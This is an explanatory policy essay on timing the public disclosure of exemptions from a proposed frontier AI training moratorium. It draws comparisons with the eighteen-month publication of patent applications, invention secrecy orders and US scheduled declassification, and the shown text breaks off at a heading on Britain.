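# Time-delayed public disclosure of exempted frontier AI training runs

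## Exemptions from a training moratorium and the question of when to publish them

Time-delayed public disclosure requires an authority to keep a record confidential for a set period and then publish it automatically. Such a rule could apply to exemptions from a moratorium on artificial intelligence (AI) training, which is a binding ban on training runs above a stated size or capability. An exemption is official permission for a run that the ban would otherwise forbid. When a regulator grants one, someone must decide when the public learns that the run took place, who carried it out and on what grounds it was allowed.

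No moratorium on AI training is in force, and no known published proposal combines one with automatic, delayed publication of its exemptions. When to publish exemptions still matters to anyone drafting a ban, because a workable ban will probably have some. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, accepts that some runs should stay legal, such as those with small computing budgets or narrow, safe purposes.

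### How large a training run is

A current AI model consists largely of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, called parameters or weights. In a training run, computers repeatedly change these numbers to make the model perform better. Using the model afterwards without changing it is called inference. The most detailed draft of a moratorium is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. It defines a training run broadly, to include pre-training, which is the long initial run on very large datasets, and the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow.

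Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations its chips perform. Totals can reach figures such as 1e24, a one followed by 24 zeros. An H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, a thousand H100s would reach 1e24 FLOP in about 23 days. Sixteen, the most that the MIRI draft would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities, would take four years.

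Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4e24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B roughly 5e24. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 models had passed 1e25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. A ban on training above 1e24 FLOP would therefore have stopped GPT-4 before it had used a tenth of its computation.

FLOP suits a legal limit because developers can estimate the number in advance and inspectors can check it against the chips. It is a poorer guide to what the finished model can do, because each year better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same amount of computation. An exemption that specifies only a number of FLOP therefore leaves much about the model's capabilities uncertain.

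### Exemptions in the MIRI draft

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its first Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would handle daily approvals and monitoring. Runs below 1e22 FLOP would need no permission. Developers would have to report runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP before they start and obtain approval. The draft would ban runs above 1e24 FLOP, as well as further training of an existing model above 1e23 FLOP.

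The treaty text has two versions, one in the appendix to the paper by Scher and colleagues and one online. They agree on all these thresholds but differ on who grants permission and who is told about it, the points most relevant to disclosure.

In the appendix, a run between the two thresholds needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present at the training facility. Either can refuse. The developer must show the Technical Body all its training code and data, but inspectors may not take any storage device out of the building. The online text is looser. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved, unless the agency has given notice that it needs more time. A run approved by default might leave no reasoned decision to publish later.

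Both versions also contain "carve-outs" for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A carve-out may allow a run larger than 1e24 FLOP under supervision, which makes it a full exemption. In the online text, each carve-out requires a two-thirds majority of the Executive Council. In the appendix, the Technical Body grants carve-outs, and any Council member can veto them.

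Under the online text, the agency "will not share information about declared training runs" unless it finds a violation, in which case it must give the treaty's member states enough information to judge the matter for themselves. The appendix drops this rule and has the Technical Body share information on declared runs with the American and Chinese governments, so that each can verify independently. The article on training sets no date for public disclosure in either version. A separate article on testing new models also restricts disclosure. As MIRI summarises it, the Technical Body may share summaries of results, but the details stay secret unless the Director-General thinks releasing them is necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction.

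Under the online rule, secrecy ends only when the agency finds a violation. This is a particular problem for exemptions because the agency helps grant them. If it approved a run carelessly or as a favour, even the member states would not hear of it unless the agency exposed its own mistake. The appendix reduces this danger, since two rival governments see the information and each has reason to distrust the other. It does not help if both have agreed to ignore the problem, or if the injured party is a company or a third country.

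### The "hardwired pause" and its open preserves

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper that takes a different approach to openness. It proposes what they call a hardwired pause, which two of them describe in a Nautilus interview, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Chip makers would stop producing chips that can train new frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training. The pause might last about ten years.

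*Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, by three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, explained the plan to newspaper readers. The Indian newspaper Mint carried an English version. The plan includes a kind of exemption, under which states could set up internationally governed "scientific preserves" where training-capable chips would remain available for "declared, transparent research workloads". A researcher who wanted to train a large model would have to do it there and openly.

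The op-ed gives the idea one sentence and does not specify to whom the work would be transparent. "Transparent" could mean published for everyone, or only fully open to inspectors from other countries. Even if it means only access for inspectors, openness is a condition of entry to the preserve, whereas the online MIRI text keeps declared runs confidential by default. The two proposals are also meant for different applicants. A preserve for science can require its users to give up secrecy because many scientists publish anyway, but a company training a medical or driving model under a carve-out would have to consider its competitors.

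### Where things stand

Neither plan is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and Nautilus notes that the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. However, some of the companies changed their position in late 2026.

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay calling for slower AI development but not a moratorium. Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe they could not.

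The essay did announce two voluntary delays. Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (the fit between a model's behaviour and human intentions). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt from the wait.

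For legislation, Amodei suggested a longer waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. These waiting periods postpone the use of a model. Unlike a disclosure delay, they don't affect when anyone publishes information about it.

Such measures would probably slow AI only modestly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the six-week delay in pre-training would delay it by two or three days. Both figures are medians from his group's own model, and he calls the waiting-period estimate highly uncertain. Lifland wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, so he has a reason to find milder measures inadequate, though he welcomed these as a step forward.

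Amodei wants governments to have the power to block frontier training that poses an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that would prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The same worry applies to decisions to exempt a run from a ban. Outsiders' limited ability to check Anthropic's delay also bears on exemptions. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter piece from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day on which pre-training begins. The piece nevertheless accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic has also begun to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who could in principle confirm the dates.

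### What counts as an abusive exemption

An exemption is abusive if the applicant obtained it through false statements or favouritism, or used it for a run other than the one approved. Honest misjudgement does not count, so if the application was truthful and the developer kept to its terms, a run that produces an unexpectedly dangerous model is a failure of the exemption system rather than an abuse of it.

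A company could label a capability run as safety research. It might apply for a run of 5e24 FLOP under the carve-out for safety evaluations, saying that it needs a strong model to test its safeguards on, then test the model for a week and use it to design its next product. The label is hard to police because the same run can serve both purposes. Anthropic's 14-day rule already has this problem on a small scale. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as capability work and what counts as exempt safety work.

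Suppose two firms file nearly identical applications to train a medical model. The regulator approves the one from a firm with friends in a powerful government and leaves the other pending. If every statement in the successful application is true, an inspector who checks the run against its permit will find nothing wrong. The favoured firm could gain a lot. In the Mint essay, the three Berkeley professors warn that a pause could turn the existing frontier developers into "privileged monopolists" unless regulation restrains them. Permission to train when rivals may not would add to that privilege.

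A developer might exceed the terms of its exemption, for example by training to 8e24 FLOP with permission for only 2e24, or by adding general-purpose data to a narrow model for reading X-rays. The MIRI draft lets the Technical Body approve a set of small changes to the training procedure in advance, and a developer might gradually try to use that list to justify larger changes. *The Closing Window* adds that someone may find ways to subvert the monitoring of chips, and that suspicion alone could be enough to undermine trust between states.

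Publication would help more in some of these cases than in others. Inspectors who can count operations on the chips may catch an overrun without public help. Detecting a false safety label depends more on expert judgement, and outside researchers who could read the technical record might see what a small inspectorate had missed. Outsiders could help most with favouritism, because the wrongdoer is the regulator or somebody close to it. To detect it, they would need to compare granted exemptions with refused applications, and they could do much of that without seeing any training code.

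### Three answers to the question of timing

A regulator that grants an exemption can keep the record confidential permanently, publish it immediately, or publish it after a fixed delay.

One argument for lasting confidentiality is that the record of a frontier training run would describe methods for getting more capability out of a given amount of computation. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research into such methods during a moratorium, because every gain in efficiency makes a secret run smaller and harder to find. A regulator that published the details of an exempted run could give evaders the knowledge that the research ban was meant to withhold. Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving research into restricted computing clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets. The blogger thezvi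 observes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to hide. Companies that withhold information from evaluators they invited would presumably tell a regulator less if they expected it to be published.

Immediate publication lets outsiders learn of a bad exemption while somebody can still act on it. On the figures above, a run of 1e24 FLOP on a few thousand chips is over within weeks. A journalist or rival who hears of it a year later can complain, but by then the model exists and its owner has had the use of it. Immediate publication may also deter careless exemptions, because an official who knows the decision will appear the next morning has a reason to write it carefully. And it avoids arguments over whether the regulator is hiding something.

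Publishing after a delay is meant to keep some of the benefits of both secrecy and scrutiny. The argument for it assumes that training details lose much of their value within a few years, as newer methods replace them, while scrutiny keeps part of its value because a late disclosure can still lead to a fine for a company or end an official's career. Fixing the date in advance also takes the decision away from people whom the record might embarrass. The argument fails if either assumption is wrong. Under a moratorium that also restricts research, old methods might stay useful to an evader for much longer than they do today. And if the prospect of punishment years later does not deter people from abusing exemptions, the delay protects them as well as the technical details.

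A regulator could publish different parts of the record at different times. On the day it grants an exemption, it could publish a short notice stating that the exemption exists, who holds it and on what ground. It could withhold the full record (the application, the decision, the technical details and the monitoring results) until the disclosure delay ends. The law would have to specify when the delay starts, such as at the grant of the exemption or the end of the run, because a long run could use up most of a delay that started at the grant before there was much to disclose. Nobody has tried this with AI training, but patent offices publish applications after eighteen months and governments declassify many secrets on a schedule.

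## The eighteen-month rule for patent applications

Patent offices run the best-known system of automatic, delayed publication. An inventor gives the office a full description of an invention, which the office keeps confidential for eighteen months and then publishes. The delay is fixed, so no official has to decide when to publish, and publication usually comes before the office has decided whether to grant a patent.

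The American rule is section 122(b) of title 35 of the United States Code. *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing*, a chapter of the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) examiners' manual, reprints it in full. The European rule is Article 93 of the European Patent Convention, which appears in the European Patent Office's (EPO) *Part IV*, the part on procedure at the office. The two rules have the same basic design, but only the American one lets applicants opt out.

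### From filing to publication

The eighteen months run from the earliest filing date the applicant claims, which is often earlier than the date of the application. Under a treaty called the Paris Convention, an inventor who files in one country has twelve months to file in others and can claim the first date, known as the priority date, in all of them. Suppose a company files in Germany in January 2026 and in the United States in January 2027, claiming the German date. The American patent office will publish the application in July 2027, six months after receiving it.

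Applicants in both systems can ask for earlier publication. At the EPO, they can also postpone publication by giving up the priority date if they notify the office in time, according to *Date of publication*, a copy of the EPO's guidelines on xepc.eu. This is risky because anything that somebody else published or filed between the priority date and the filing date can then defeat the patent.

Until a patent application is published, American officials may not even tell outsiders that it exists. An employee who leaks one risks suspension, dismissal and criminal penalties. The public therefore learns of an application and its contents at the same time. Patent law has no equivalent of a short public notice on the first day with details to follow.

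The EPO then publishes the description, the claims (the numbered statements that define what the applicant wants to own) and the drawings, all as filed, together with an abstract. If the search report is ready, the EPO attaches it, as the *European Patent Guide* explains. This report lists earlier documents that bear on whether the invention is new. In the United States, publication also opens the papers in the patent office's file, and anyone can order copies for a fee. American law requires a description good enough for a person with ordinary skill in the field to make and use the invention.

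An American applicant can black out part of the text only if it left the same part out of its foreign applications, and it must deliver the redacted copy within sixteen months of the earliest filing date. If a skilled reader can no longer learn from the remaining text how to make and use what a claim covers, the applicant loses the right to royalties on that claim for the period before the patent is granted.

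Applicants can still avoid publication by withdrawing early enough. The EPO does not publish an application that is finally refused or withdrawn before the technical preparations for publication end, according to its *Preliminary and formalities examination*. The USPTO likewise does not publish an application that is no longer pending. An older chapter of its manual, *Statutory Invention Registration (SIR) and Pre-Grant Publication (PG Pub)*, has a section on "Express Abandonment to Avoid Publication". So an applicant who receives a discouraging search report, or who decides that secrecy is worth more than a patent, can withdraw and keep the invention secret.

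A regulator could not sensibly let the holder of a training exemption avoid disclosure this way once the run had begun. The model might already exist, and withdrawing the application would only hide the decision that allowed it.

The American opt-out is narrow. The applicant must request it in the original filing and certify that nobody has filed, or will file, an application for the same invention in a country or under a treaty that requires eighteen-month publication. Under USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication*, the applicant must positively intend not to file abroad, so merely having no plans to do so is not enough. A single international application rules out the request, even if the applicant abandoned it before publication. An applicant who opts out and later files abroad must tell the office within 45 days or lose the American application.

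If applicants opt out, their application stays secret until a patent is granted, and generally remains secret if none is. The rule also doesn't cover provisional applications (simplified filings that hold a date for a later full one) or applications for design patents, which protect how a product looks.

### Why eighteen months

The usual explanation for the eighteen months is administrative. The first twelve are the priority year, during which the applicant decides where else to seek protection. The remaining six give the office time to receive the last foreign filings, search the earlier literature and prepare the text for publication. The rules fit this explanation, since the period runs from the priority date and the EPO attaches the search report when it is ready. However, the explanation is inferred from the design of the rules, as neither Article 93 nor section 122 gives a reason for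 the number.

The United States adopted the eighteen-month period from abroad. The 1973 version of the EPO's *Part IV* already contained it, when the American office still kept applications secret until it granted a patent. Congress changed this with the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, which took effect for applications filed from 29 November 2000. The relevant part of the Act, titled "Domestic Publication of Patent Applications Published Abroad" according to a USPTO notice on the new rules, was meant to bring American practice into line with that of other countries. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had signed a letter warning that the bill would damage small inventors, and Congress added the opt-out partly in response.

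Nobody in this history seems to have measured how quickly inventions lose their value as secrets. The same eighteen months apply to a drug that may sell for decades and to a circuit design that may be obsolete within two years. A legislator who copied the number for AI training records would be copying a filing timetable that allows for a priority year, which developers who train models don't have to wait for. How long their details stay valuable depends on the pace of AI progress, which patent law doesn't measure.

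### What the applicant gets in return

An applicant accepts publication because it hopes for a patent, which usually lets its owner stop others from using the invention without permission until twenty years after filing. Rivals can read the published description, and anyone can use the invention once the patent expires.

A rival could copy an invention after the application is published but before the patent is granted. American law addresses this with provisional rights, which apply only if the office later grants the patent. The owner can then claim a reasonable royalty from anyone who used the invention during that period and actually knew of the published application. The granted claims must be substantially the same as the published ones, so an applicant whose claims narrow a great deal during examination may get nothing for the period. European law also provides a form of provisional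 protection.

Publication also helps competitors. Under the old American system, an applicant could keep an application pending in secret for years while an industry developed around the same idea, then obtain a patent and demand payment. Lawyers called such patents "submarine" patents. *Publication of Pending Nonprovisional Applications*, a chapter in a legal reference work, describes how they turned companies into potential infringers without warning, and credits eighteen-month publication with greatly reducing the problem.

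Outsiders can also read an application while the office is still considering it. Squires (2026), the director of the American office, reported that in February 2026 applicants waited an average of 22.2 months for the examiner's first decision and 27.9 months for the end of the process. An application with no earlier priority date is therefore published about ten months before the process ends, on average. For one that claims a foreign date twelve months earlier, the gap is nearly two years.

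During that time, the public can affect the result by sending the examiner earlier patents or articles. Anyone may do this for at least six months after publication, unless the office decides to allow the patent sooner, but must pay a fee and briefly explain why the documents matter. Congress barred anyone from starting a formal protest or opposition between publication and grant without the applicant's written consent.

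An eighteen-month delay would work differently for training exemptions. Approval and training might each take only a few weeks, so even if the delay started with the application, both the decision and the run could be more than a year old at publication. By then, outsiders could usually only review the decision, whereas publishing a patent application lets them contribute to the decision on it.

### Secrecy orders

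The U.S. government blocks some patent applications from being published at eighteen months. It does this under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which made permanent a power that Congress had first created for wartime. The Act's current text is in the U.S. Code under *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*.

If the government has a property interest in an invention, the head of the interested agency can tell the Commissioner of Patents that publication might harm national security, and the Commissioner must then order secrecy. The patent office first screens applications for private inventions. If the Commissioner thinks publication might be harmful, he opens the file to the defence agencies, and everyone who reads it must sign and date an acknowledgement. If an agency head concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner must order secrecy.

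A secrecy order blocks publication and the grant of the patent, and it bars the inventor from revealing the invention. A knowing violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and two years in prison, according to the law firm Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*. Inventors can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but they may not know what they are arguing against. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) explains that the list of topics that trigger a review is classified. A 1971 version, since released, included inflatable boats and solar generators.

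The Act also lets inventors claim compensation, but few can prove a loss. An inventor who may not show an invention to customers will struggle to prove what those customers would have paid for it. Sierra IP Law describes *Constant v. United States*, in which a court accepted that lost financing and licences could support a claim, but the inventor recovered nothing after a trial because his evidence of damages was speculative.

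On paper, a peacetime secrecy order lasts no more than one year. It can be renewed only if the agency that requested it makes an "affirmative determination" that the national interest still requires secrecy. An order issued or in force during a war lasts until one year after hostilities end, and one issued or in force during a declared national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends.

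In practice, agencies renew almost everything. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the patent office's own counts:

| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

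Over five years, the government imposed 674 secrecy orders and lifted 81. Even at the 2024 rate of 40 a year, lifting all the orders in force would take about 160 years if it imposed no new ones. The video transcript *Your patent sucks*, a less official source, puts the total for fiscal 2025 at 6,543.

The reviews may be careful despite these figures. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) found that most orders cover inventions developed with government support, and many military inventions may deserve decades of secrecy. But outsiders cannot tell a careful renewal from a routine one, because the government withholds both the inventions and its current criteria. Anyone writing extension rules for exempted training runs should consider that a yearly review, conducted in private by the agency that wanted the secrecy, has ended very few orders.

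There is also no good evidence on what the inventions are worth when they are released. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) asked whether inventors had patented any of the inventions that the government released that year, and the patent office had no record of any such patents. However, the Federation asked within weeks of the end of the fiscal year, and patents take much longer than that to issue.

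The best study of the effects of secrecy orders is the economist Daniel Gross's *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023). It covers the Second World War, when the government imposed about 11,200 orders, and nearly all of those still in force were lifted when the war ended. Gross compared firms and technical fields that the orders had hit hard with others. Affected firms shifted their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960. The orders also held back commercial use of the hidden inventions and later inventions that would have built on them. However, they do appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

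Gross treats the lost follow-on work as a drawback, as most economists would. But his evidence suggests that compulsory secrecy can slow a field for years, and a government whose moratorium also restricted research might welcome some of that slowdown.

### The effects of earlier publication

The 1999 Act gave economists an unusual opportunity to study the effects of earlier publication, because it brought publication forward for most American applications from a known date. Before the Act took effect, applications stayed secret until examination ended. Under that rule, applications filed in 2001 would have stayed secret for about 38 months on average.

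*Forced Out of the Closet* (2003), by Daniel Johnson and David Popp, used older American patents to predict whom the change would expose. A patent granted within eighteen months would have lost no secrecy under the new rule, while one that took four years would have lost two and a half years of it. Patents that later inventors cited often, a common sign of importance, had tended to take longer to be granted. The most important inventions would therefore lose the most secrecy, as the rule's opponents feared.

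Inventors were less worried about early publication than their defenders were. In *Disclosing Patents' Secrets* (2015), Stuart Graham and Deepak Hegde examined all 1.81 million applications from 1996 to 2005 that had become American patents by mid-2012. About half of the applicants also sought protection abroad and so could not opt out. Among the rest, only about 15 per cent chose secrecy over publication at eighteen months. Small American inventors, whom the opt-out was supposed to help, chose secrecy about as often as large American firms (16.9 against 16.4 per cent).

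The owners of the most influential inventions were especially willing to publish. Of the 198 patents from small American inventors that ranked in the top one per cent by citations, only one stayed secret until it was granted. Patents filed in 2001 and kept secret until grant received an average of 7.8 citations over ten years, compared with 11.0 for those whose applicants sought no foreign protection but still let the office publish the application. NYU Stern, the business school where Hegde worked, suggested in its summary of the study that early publication helps inventors show investors and possible licensees what they have.

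Some of the evidence suggests the opposite, particularly for the applicants who most resemble AI developers. Inventors in computing and communications asked for secrecy about twice as often as those in chemistry. Large American firms also paid to keep their initially secret patents in force more often than their published ones, which suggests that they hid some of their more valuable inventions. Firms with thousands of employees train most frontier models, so this group matters more here than the small inventors Congress was interested in.

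A larger limitation, which Graham and Hegde acknowledge, is that the study covers only people who had already decided to patent and would have to reveal the invention when the patent was granted. They were choosing between publication at eighteen months and publication somewhat later. A company that wanted to keep a method secret for good would not have applied and so would not appear in the data. The 85 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of whether AI developers would tolerate publication of training methods they have chosen to guard as trade secrets.

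Unsuccessful patent applicants are a closer match to the holder of a training exemption, because they disclosed their inventions and received no exclusive rights. Graham and Hegde also counted 514,397 applications from the first five years of the new rule that applicants abandoned before a grant. Only 9.3 per cent had asked for secrecy. Most of the other applicants had their inventions published and got nothing in return, except those who withdrew before publication or won a patent abroad. This shows that many inventors will risk disclosure without compensation, but they had a chance of winning a patent when they took that risk. An exemption holder would know from the start that publication was certain and would bring no patent.

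*Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023), by Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu, examined how readers used the information. It compared American patents with European "twins" for the same inventions, whose publication date the Act had not changed. After the Act, American patents received more citations and received them sooner. Very similar patents overlapped less and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which the economists interpreted as a sign that companies were wasting less effort on duplicate inventions. Listed firms in fields with longer delays before the grant, where the Act revealed the most, also raised their research spending. A one-standard-deviation longer delay was associated with an increase of about 4 per cent.

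Stefano Baruffaldi and Markus Simeth reached a similar result with a different method in *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion* (2020). They compared American applications filed just before and just after 29 November 2000, which should have differed little apart from the publication rule. They measured the spread of knowledge by counting citations in EPO patents, because the Act had not changed how examiners or applicants cite there. Inventions under the new rule received more citations.

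Both studies support the claim that earlier publication spreads technical knowledge. Citations are an imperfect measure of this, since an inventor can cite a document without learning from it or learn from it without citing it, but the studies agree despite using different comparisons. The spread of knowledge is the best-documented benefit of patent publication, but under a moratorium it would help evaders, which is a reason to delay publishing the technical part of an exemption record or to leave some of it out.

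### How far the comparison holds

A patent applicant keeps a legal claim to the invention after publication, but the law protects a trade secret only while it stays secret. A developer whose training schedule and data mixture appeared in a public register could not stop competitors from using them. The developer could try to patent its methods first, but many training details are probably too minor or too close to existing practice to qualify. Even a valid patent would be hard to enforce against a rival that used the method inside its own data centre.

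The moratorium would reduce this loss, because competitors that read about a better way to train a large model could not legally use it in a large run without their own exemption. They could still use it in the smaller runs that the rules permit, and governments outside the agreement could use it at any scale. The developer would have less protection than a patent owner but more than a company whose secrets leak today.

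The purposes of publication also differ. A patent office publishes the full technical description so that other people can learn how to make the invention. An exemption record would mainly let people check an official decision. To do that, they need to know who applied, what the applicant promised, who approved the run and why, and whether the computation stayed within the limit. Competitors would learn very little about training from most of these facts, so a regulator could release them much sooner than eighteen months without giving up what the patent delay protects.

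This separation is imperfect, because proof that a safety label is false may lie in technical details such as the choice of training data. The contrast with patents is also imperfect, since the US patent office opens its file along with the description and invites readers to send in evidence that an invention is not new. But patent law can rely on competitors to do much of this checking, because they risk having to pay for a bad patent. AI developers would have a similar motive to examine an exemption that let a rival train when they could not, but they would also have a motive to read the technical record to learn the rival's methods.

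A defender of disclosure can reply that the developer is not entitled to the exemption. It is a valuable privilege, and the state could require disclosure in return, as it does for a patent. A developer that valued its secrets more than the exemption could decline to apply, as companies already do when they choose trade secrecy over patents. The exemption may even work like a patent, if it leaves the holder as the only firm with a new model of a certain kind.

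The reply answers the complaint that publication would be unfair to the holder, provided that the developer knew the terms before it applied. It does not show that any particular disclosure requirement is wise. A patent lasts for years after the application is published and covers what the applicant disclosed, whereas an exemption covers one run and might lose its commercial value when somebody else obtained permission for a better model. If the requirement were too demanding, a company with a useful medical model might not apply, while an applicant that cared little about its training secrets, or planned to keep the important ones out of the record, still would. No study of patents measures how developers would respond to such terms.

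If a published record helped somebody train a dangerous model in secret, the harm would also fall on people who had received no exemption and agreed to no terms, and the exemption holder cannot accept that risk on their behalf. Patent law addresses the equivalent problem with secrecy orders, which block publication when a government believes it would endanger others.

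## Scheduled declassification of government secrets

Secrecy orders on inventions have no final date, and agencies renew nearly all of them. In principle, the American government has a stricter rule for most of its other secrets. When officials classify a document, they must set a date for the classification to end, and it ends then unless somebody obtains an exception. This is the largest precedent for a disclosure delay on exempted training runs, and it is old enough that its failures are well documented.

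The current rules are in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Barack Obama signed on 29 December that year. A president can replace an executive order, which binds government agencies, without asking Congress. This one has remained in force through three changes of administration, and no replacement is known. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, still treated it as the governing text on 17 August 2026. On that day its director signed new appeal procedures, which he announced in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

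### How a document gets its date

Officials may classify information only if they can identify or describe the damage to national security that its release might cause. They must then choose a date or an event that will end the classification, such as the end of a military operation or the retirement of a weapon. If they cannot name an earlier date or event, the document stays classified for ten years, or for up to 25 if they judge it sensitive enough. Anyone who copies secrets from several documents into a new one must carry over the longest of their classification periods. These time limits do not apply to the identities of human intelligence sources or to key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

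A further rule covers records that had no initial declassification date or whose date an official later extended. All classified records of permanent historical value lose their classification on 31 December of the year in which they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. A memo from September 2001 is due for declassification on 31 December 2026.

The head of an agency can exempt specific information from the 25-year rule on nine grounds, including that its release would reveal intelligence methods still in use or active war plans, help with weapons of mass destruction, or seriously harm relations with a foreign government. The agency must apply at least a year before the information is due to be declassified, describe the information, explain why it needs more time, and propose a new date or an "independently verifiable event". The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel,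 a committee of officials from the State, Defense and Justice Departments and other bodies, can refuse the exemption or shorten it. An agency head who disagrees can appeal to the president.

Exempted records come up for declassification again at 50 years. At that point, only human sources and key weapons designs stay exempt by default, though agencies can propose other exemptions in extraordinary cases. The next limit is 75 years, and an agency can keep specific information secret for longer if the panel formally approves.

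Smaller provisions can delay declassification further. If an agency keeps related records in one block, the 25 years run from the newest of them, so a letter from 1990 in a file that closed in 2000 can stay classified until the end of 2025. An agency can also take up to five more years for tapes and other media that are hard to review, and up to three for records it overlooked. David (2013), in *The American Archivist*, traced how such grounds for delay built up. President George W. Bush's 2003 order kept three earlier grounds and added four, and Obama's order kept all seven with some changes.

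### When the date arrives

Agencies review records before the deadline because anything they miss is declassified with the rest. A record often contains information from more than one agency. If a State Department cable quotes a CIA report, for example, the National Declassification Center, which Obama's order created within the National Archives, refers the cable to the CIA. The CIA then has one year to decide whether its information should stay classified. If it doesn't decide in time, its information in the cable is automatically declassified. Reviewers black out any passages that qualify for an exemption, and the center checks the result.

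The public may still have to wait, because the center publishes lists of records it has finished processing and researchers must then ask to see them. The National Archives warns in *NARA and Declassification* (2026) that records on its latest list may still contain sensitive information and need further review, for example to protect privacy. A law on training exemptions would therefore have to require publication, because a record whose confidentiality merely ended on a certain date could remain unread in the regulator's files.

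People who do not want to wait can ask an agency to review a particular document. If the agency refuses, they can appeal within the agency and then to the panel, which is very slow. According to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), the panel decided 14 appeals that year, closed 44 as invalid or withdrawn, and received 34 new ones. At that net rate, the panel would need 50 years to clear the roughly 1,200 appeals that were waiting, and in August 2026 the total was still above 1,200. ISOO acknowledged that more than half of the cases had reached the panel because an agency missed its own time limit. The new procedures let the panel send these cases back to the agencies, which would shorten the panel's list but return the requesters to the offices that had failed to answer them.

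When the panel does decide, the requester often wins. The 14 appeals covered 33 documents, and the panel declassified 20 in full and six in part. One set concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961, and its case number suggests that the appeal had been pending since 2014. These results show that agencies had kept some documents secret for decades without good reason, though not that agencies are wrong most of the time, since people probably appeal when they have a strong case.

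### The backlog

The government-wide figures below come from ISOO's *1997 Annual Report* and *Report to the President 2004*, infoDOCKET's *Access to Information* (2016), and the National Archives.

| Fiscal year | Pages reviewed | Pages declassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | not given | 204,050,369 |
| 2004 | not given | 28,413,690 |
| 2015 | 87,192,858 | 36,779,589 |
| 2016 | 102,172,703 | 43,943,600 |

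The 1997 figure is probably so high because the first order with an automatic deadline had taken effect in October 1995, and agencies were declassifying decades of old documents in bulk. In 2015 and 2016, they declassified only 42 and 43 per cent of the pages they reviewed.

ISOO's report for fiscal 2024 has no such totals, but it lists the equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees working mainly on declassification, down from the 1,877 reported a year earlier. Some of this drop may be due to changes in how agencies count, as the costs they report to ISOO also vary widely from year to year. Only 390 of the 1,384 worked on automatic declassification, while 539 handled freedom-of-information requests.

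The National Declassification Center inherited a backlog of 357 million pages, which President Obama wanted cleared by the end of 2013. With less than five months left, reviewers had finished the quality check on about 278 million pages but had completed the whole process for only 118 million, according to infoDOCKET's *New from NARA National Declassification Center Issues Seventh Report* (2013). By then, the center had sped up from 1 million pages a month in 2011 to 5 million, Federal News Network reported.

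Recent output looks far smaller. The center completed 304,179 pages in the first three months of 2025, according to its *New Records Released 2025 Second Quarter Release List* (2025). Its list for April to September 2026 has 107 entries and no page count. The old and new figures may measure different stages of the work, but that alone can't explain a fall from millions of pages a month to about 100,000.

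ISOO has itself recommended ending the current automatic system. It argued that the system cannot keep up with existing paper records, let alone the digital records agencies create every day, and that agencies will probably never declassify most of this material. Software might help. The State Department began using AI to review old diplomatic cables in 2022, and the process had covered 450,000 by June 2024.

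### Britain's move from 30 years to 20

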